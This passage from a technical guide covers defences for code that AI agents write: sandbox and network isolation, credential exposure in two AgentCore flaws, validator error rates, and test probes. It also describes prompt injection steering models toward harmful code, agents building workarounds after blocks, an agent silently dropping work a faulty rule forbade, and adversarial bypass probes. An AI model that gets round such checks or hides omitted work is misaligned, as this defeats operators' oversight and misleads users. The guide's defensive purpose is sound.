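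Code can also do harm over the network, and most agents need some network access. Blocking disk access doesn't stop the code from using an internal service that accepts requests from every computer on the same network. For example, moving the code to a container wouldn't fix the web-request flaw in smolagents from the last section if the container could reach the same services. An agent with open network access could also attack other organisations' systems, even if the sandbox fully protected the host.

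A list of permitted servers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it because, as Wang and Zheng point out, an attacker's service may share an internet address with a permitted one. Sandlock can also check the method, server name and path of each web request, so a developer could let an agent read from a service but not upload to it. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed program trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt its requests.

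Credentials are the remaining weakness of isolation. If the host puts a password in the sandbox, the agent's code can use it anywhere it works, and the receiving service can't easily tell this from normal use.

### Two failed filters and a virtual machine that held

Two flaws in the software for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, show how much the credentials matter. AgentCore runs agents' code in Firecracker virtual machines. The `install_packages()` function in its Python library builds an installation command from a list of package names and runs it inside the sandbox.

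In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) reported that the function checked package names against an incomplete denylist. A crafted name could make the installer fetch packages from an attacker's server or expose files in the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company BeyondTrust found that a crafted name could also run shell commands. AWS replaced the denylist with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust bypassed that rule using the part of a package name that selects optional extras. Five weeks after the first notice, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced another fix, in version 1.18.1.

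According to BeyondTrust, the virtual machine's isolation held. This is only modest evidence that Firecracker is secure, since the published accounts describe attacks on the filter, not on Firecracker. But it shows the value of a boundary that doesn't depend on the filter, because each flaw would have given the attacker control of the host if the same command had run there directly.

The sandbox exists to run untrusted code, so the main risk from an attacker running commands there was the theft of temporary AWS credentials, which some customers' sandboxes contained. An attacker could get them only if three conditions held: outside input reached `install_packages()`, the library was a vulnerable version, and the developer had given the sandbox a role with access to other AWS services. What the attacker could do next depended on that role's permissions, and the activity could look legitimate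 in the logs.

AWS advises developers not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. This advice is hard to follow with a code agent, which often chooses its own packages, but the host can check each request against a fixed list of approved packages. BeyondTrust recommends giving the sandbox no role if its code doesn't need AWS, and a role with very few permissions if it does.

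The software company Red Hat describes a stricter arrangement for its own platform, in which credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent's code sends a request without a password, and software at the network boundary adds it. The code can't read or copy the password. But if the boundary adds it to every request, a hostile program can still do whatever the password permits, so the requests need the same kind of checks as the payments in `handle`.

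## When is a validator worth having, and how is it tested?

Suppose the agent's code runs in an isolated worker with only a copy of the account. To pay a bill of 300, the code raises the copy's limit and calls `pay` on the copy. The agent then tells the user that it has paid the bill. The host is safe, but the supplier hasn't received any money. A validator that rejected `account.limit = 300` would have stopped the program, and its error message could have instructed the model to send a payment request instead.

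So a validator can be useful even when isolation is already in place, mostly because it catches mistakes.

### Errors that the model can correct

Forge is a sandbox for model-written JavaScript. In a comment at the top of *validator.rs*, the file that checks code before it runs, the developers call the checks "defense-in-depth" and name the V8 isolate, an instance of Google's JavaScript engine with its own memory, as the real security boundary. They expect the checks to catch common escape patterns early, give better error messages and keep prompt injection away from the runtime. The first two aims are realistic, but the third is overstated, because injected text can lead a model to write ordinary code that pays a stranger.

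A good error message includes the permitted alternative. One of Forge's tests checks that when a program lacks the outer function Forge requires, the error message includes the expected form.

A model's ability to act on a validator's message depends on the model and on the size of the change required. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analyser Semgrep while models were writing Python, removed the flagged code and passed the warning to the model. Where Semgrep had flagged `eval`, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a working, secure program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none that had worked before. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, did so in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23. It did better when the fix was to swap an unsafe XML parser for a safe one, solving 9 of 99 cases and breaking 6. These results suggest that a rule requiring the agent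 to write `table["amount"]` instead of `table.amount` should cause little trouble, while a ban on class definitions may force it to redesign the program.

Models also tend to act on warnings that are wrong. In one of the benchmarks, the tasks required a server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep had a rule against that. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. *SecReason* (2026) reports a similar test with rules that fired on harmless code. When the warning came after the program was complete, the model accepted it and tried to remove the harmless code in 75% of 92 rounds.

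False positives are worse from a validator in one respect, because the program won't run until the model complies. If a rule wrongly blocks `chart.title = "March bills"`, the agent may deliver a chart without a title and never mention it. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out false warnings before the model sees them, which for a validator means fixing the rule.

### Accidents, repeat runs and records

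Many workers keep running between steps so that the agent can reuse its variables. If the agent runs `statistics.median = min` in its second step, calls to `statistics.median` in later steps will return the minimum instead of the median. Isolation protects the host from this, but not the agent's own work. Restarting the worker after every step would undo the change, but the agent would lose its variables.

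A validator can also make runs easier to repeat, by rejecting code that reads the clock, uses random numbers without a fixed seed or keeps values in global variables. The developer still has to pin the software versions. *From Language Models to Control Policies* publishes the exact version of every dependency, because its controllers' scores depend on the version of the simulator. Some variation is also invisible in the source code. Python may loop over a set of strings in a different order each time it starts, unless the host sets the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed number.

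The host should also record the validator's refusals. *STELP*, for example, stores structured logs for auditing. A useful entry would contain the program, the rule it broke, the versions of Python and the validator, and a list of the documents the model had read. If an agent starts trying to access `__class__` after opening a particular web page, somebody should inspect that page. The host should log accepted programs too, because they include any that the validator should have refused.

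### When the validator is the only barrier

All of these benefits remain even if the validator occasionally misses a bad program. A program that gets past Forge's checks still runs inside the isolate, whereas in the smolagents escape that OSV describes, a program that got past the checks was already running on the host.

A validator is more likely to miss something when outsiders can influence what the model reads. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on ten code models. A syntax-tree screen caught 32.1% of the vulnerable outputs, and a language model acting as judge caught 71.0%. These figures are approximate because automatic detectors decided which outputs counted as vulnerable, but neither screen came close to stopping the attack.

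Isolation also affects how precise the error messages can be. A precise message helps a model fix its mistake, but it can also show an attacker what to try next. That risk is acceptable when there is a real isolation boundary behind the validator.

### What error rates mean in practice

Suppose a validator checks 10,000 programs, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show how the numbers behave:

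| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 rejections are correct, or about 15%. With the same validator, that share would fall to about 2% if only 10 of the 10,000 programs were harmful. In general, if a share p of programs is harmful, and the validator catches a share d of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the others, the share of rejections that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

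Intrusion detection systems monitor computers for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) argued that because attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and that the rate may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000.

A validator can be useful with far more false alarms than that, because most rejections go back to the model and require just one more attempt. The validator in the example also cuts harmful programs from 1% of those submitted to about 0.1% of those that run. But anyone who searches its log for attackers will find that 495 of its 585 entries are false alarms.

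The invented rates may be too generous. On one benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that among one model's working applications, those that Semgrep flagged were no more likely to be exploitable (38.6%) than the whole group (41.0%). On another benchmark, Semgrep and a similar tool flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs. Careless security flaws are harder to find than attribute writes, though, so a validator with narrow rules could do much better at catching what it forbids.

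### An author who keeps trying

The table counts each program once, but an attacker, or a model trying to finish its task, can submit another version after every refusal. If each version independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n versions does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 52% for seven versions and 88% for 20.

This calculation assumes that the chance stays at 10%, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody stops the author. None of these is quite true:

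- A validator gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so resubmitting it achieves nothing, and near-copies will mostly fail for the same reason. This makes 88% too high.
- An author who learns from the error messages improves with each attempt, which makes it too low.
- Someone with a copy of the validator can practise elsewhere and submit only the version that works. The host then sees one attempt and no refusals.

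The calculation shows only that a 90% catch rate on single programs is a poor measure of how well a validator stops an author who keeps trying. It does not predict that a real attacker would succeed 88% of the time.

Agents keep trying when they are blocked, even without an attacker. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 89 programming tasks under limits set by the operating system. Under the strictest policy, runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. On solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source. Most of these workarounds are what a user would want, but the same persistence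 would also lead an agent to probe a validator.

The host can limit the number of attempts. With a limit of three, the 88% falls to 27% under the same assumptions. It's probably better still to set a different limit for each rule, so that an agent gets several chances to rewrite a `lambda` but a second attempt to reach `__class__` ends the task.

### Testing both verdicts

A validator needs at least one program that it should accept and one that it should reject for each form of syntax. The pairs should be as similar as possible, so that only the forbidden part can explain the difference. Here are a few for the small validator from the third section:

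```python
PAIRS = [
    ("total += 5", "account.limit += 5", "change or delete"),
    ("for n in bills: pass", "for account.limit in bills: pass", "change or delete"),
    ("del total", "del account.limit", "change or delete"),
    ("print('__class__')", "print(account.__class__)", "name __class__"),
    ("import math", "import os", "import only math"),
]

for good, bad, reason in PAIRS:
    validate(good)
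    try:
        validate(bad)
    except ValueError as error:
        assert reason in str(error)
    else:
        raise AssertionError(f"accepted: {bad}")
```

Each test case includes part of the expected error message, because without it a test can pass for the wrong reason. For example, the validator rejects `with open("x") as account.limit: pass` because of `open`, so a test that checks only for rejection would still pass if someone deleted the rule on attributes. A developer can look for such weak tests by switching off one rule at a time and checking that at least one test fails.

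Forge's tests follow a similar plan. They check that the validator rejects `process.env.SECRET` but accepts `data.process.status` and a string containing "eval(is bad)". They also check that it rejects `eval` spelled with a Cyrillic "е", which looks the same as the Latin letter. JavaScript treats that spelling as a different name, so the program wouldn't have reached `eval` anyway. A Python suite should instead test names spelled with full-width letters, which Python converts to ordinary ones.

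The validator can also crash. The audit tool in the steel study did so on 2 of 174 functions, one of several defects that led the researchers to conclude that such tools "need tests of their own". If a validator raises an unexpected error, the host should reject the program.

### Measuring lost function

To measure how much useful work the rules prevent, the developer needs complete programs that agents wrote for real tasks, because short test cases don't show this. Ideally the programs date from before the validator existed, since later ones are already written to follow the rules. They should also be different from the programs used to choose the rules; STELP's test lacked this separation. The sample has to be fairly large, because a validator that wrongly rejects 1% of programs still has a 5% chance of accepting 300 in a row.

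A rejection matters less if the agent can easily write the program another way. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether this was possible by replaying each task's reference solution under their strictest policy. Of the 89 solutions, 50 worked unchanged, and the researchers could rewrite another 32 to comply. The remaining 7 tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbids.

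The replay predicted which tasks agents would struggle with. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change the researchers consider indistinguishable from noise. A developer could run the same kind of replay with a validator before running any agent, and it would cost almost nothing.

The measurement can also be wrong. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. They built it in the folder they were allowed to use, but the scoring software checked only the places where administrators install programs, so every run under the strictest policy failed. After the researchers corrected the scoring, 80.6% of the runs passed.

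### Known gaps and upgrades

Some gaps will stay open because closing them would block too much. They belong in the test suite, as with the `dict.update` gap in django-moo's *moo.core.tests.test_security_sandbox*. The small validator can't stop a method from changing a dictionary, and its developer could record this with pytest, a common testing tool:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="methods can change settings")
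def test_settings_update():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        validate("account.settings.update(limit=500)")
```

The first line marks the test as an expected failure. If a later change closes the gap, pytest reports an error, and the developer can make the test an ordinary one. Until then, anyone who reads the suite can see what the validator doesn't cover.

The developer should run the whole suite again before each upgrade of Python or a library. Old tests can't cover new features, so two more checks are useful. One fails if any node type in the `ast` module is missing from the tests. The other compares the names in each permitted module with a saved list. On Python 3.15, this second check would report `math.integer`, and a person could then decide whether to allow it.

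### The probes in *Permission Denied*

A validator can pass every test on a developer's computer and still not protect the running system, perhaps because a setting switches it off or a second route skips it. Davidovich and colleagues address this problem for their operating-system limits by testing each sandbox before the agent starts. They use three kinds of probes, which would suit a validator as well:

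| Probe | In *Permission Denied* | For the payment host |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Tries each forbidden operation | `account.limit = 500` |
| Adversarial | Tries to bypass the limits through nested shells, raw network addresses, other ports and child processes | `for account.limit in [500]: pass`; `f = setattr` |
| Enablement | Tries operations that should work | `account.pay(1)`; `totals["March"] = 125` |

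The enablement probes are the easiest to forget. A validator that rejected every program would pass all the others.

If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the sandbox, start a new one, and never count the failure against the agent. They don't run the agent if they can't establish a restriction. They also remove the files that the probes created. For the same reason, a payment host should use a test account. It should also send the probes along the same route as the agent's code and check afterwards that the limit is still 100.

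Passing these probes means the restrictions are switched on and resist the bypasses somebody thought of. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hinder agents, and don't claim to have measured how well the restrictions stop attackers.

### Choosing the protection

Whether a system needs a validator depends mostly on who can influence the prompt, what the process can reach, and whether the agent's code shares objects with the host. Anyone who wrote a web page, email, invoice or data file that the agent reads can influence the prompt, which means that far fewer agents have only trusted input than their developers may think.

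| Who can influence the prompt | What the code can reach | Shares host objects | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted people | Nothing valuable | Either | A validator if its error messages save time |
| Only trusted people | Valuable live objects | Yes | A validator and guards against mistakes, with a backup of the data |
| Only trusted people | Private files or passwords | No | OS-level limits on the worker; validator optional |
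| Outsiders | Nothing valuable outside the worker | No | OS-level isolation, including network limits; validator optional |
| Outsiders | Payments or other actions, through requests | No | The same isolation, plus checks on every request |
| Outsiders | Anything valuable | Yes | Move the code to a worker, or use an interpreter with its own objects |

Developers should sometimes leave the validator out. For example, if an agent analyses tables with pandas in a disposable worker, a strict rule on attribute assignment will reject a lot of valid code and prevent little harm. A few rules against the mistakes seen in the logs would be more useful.

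The second row relies on the model as well as the people, so it doesn't suit a host where a wrong payment would be expensive or hard to reverse, unless the payment service enforces the limit itself.

Developers can also change which row they are in. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security company NCC Group, recommends using agent-written Python only for logic, mathematics, handling text, and calling tools and other agents. It says developers should write specific tools, with their own constraints, for databases, the internet and other services. An agent that needs one figure from a customer database would then call a function that returns it, and the agent's code would never hold a database connection.
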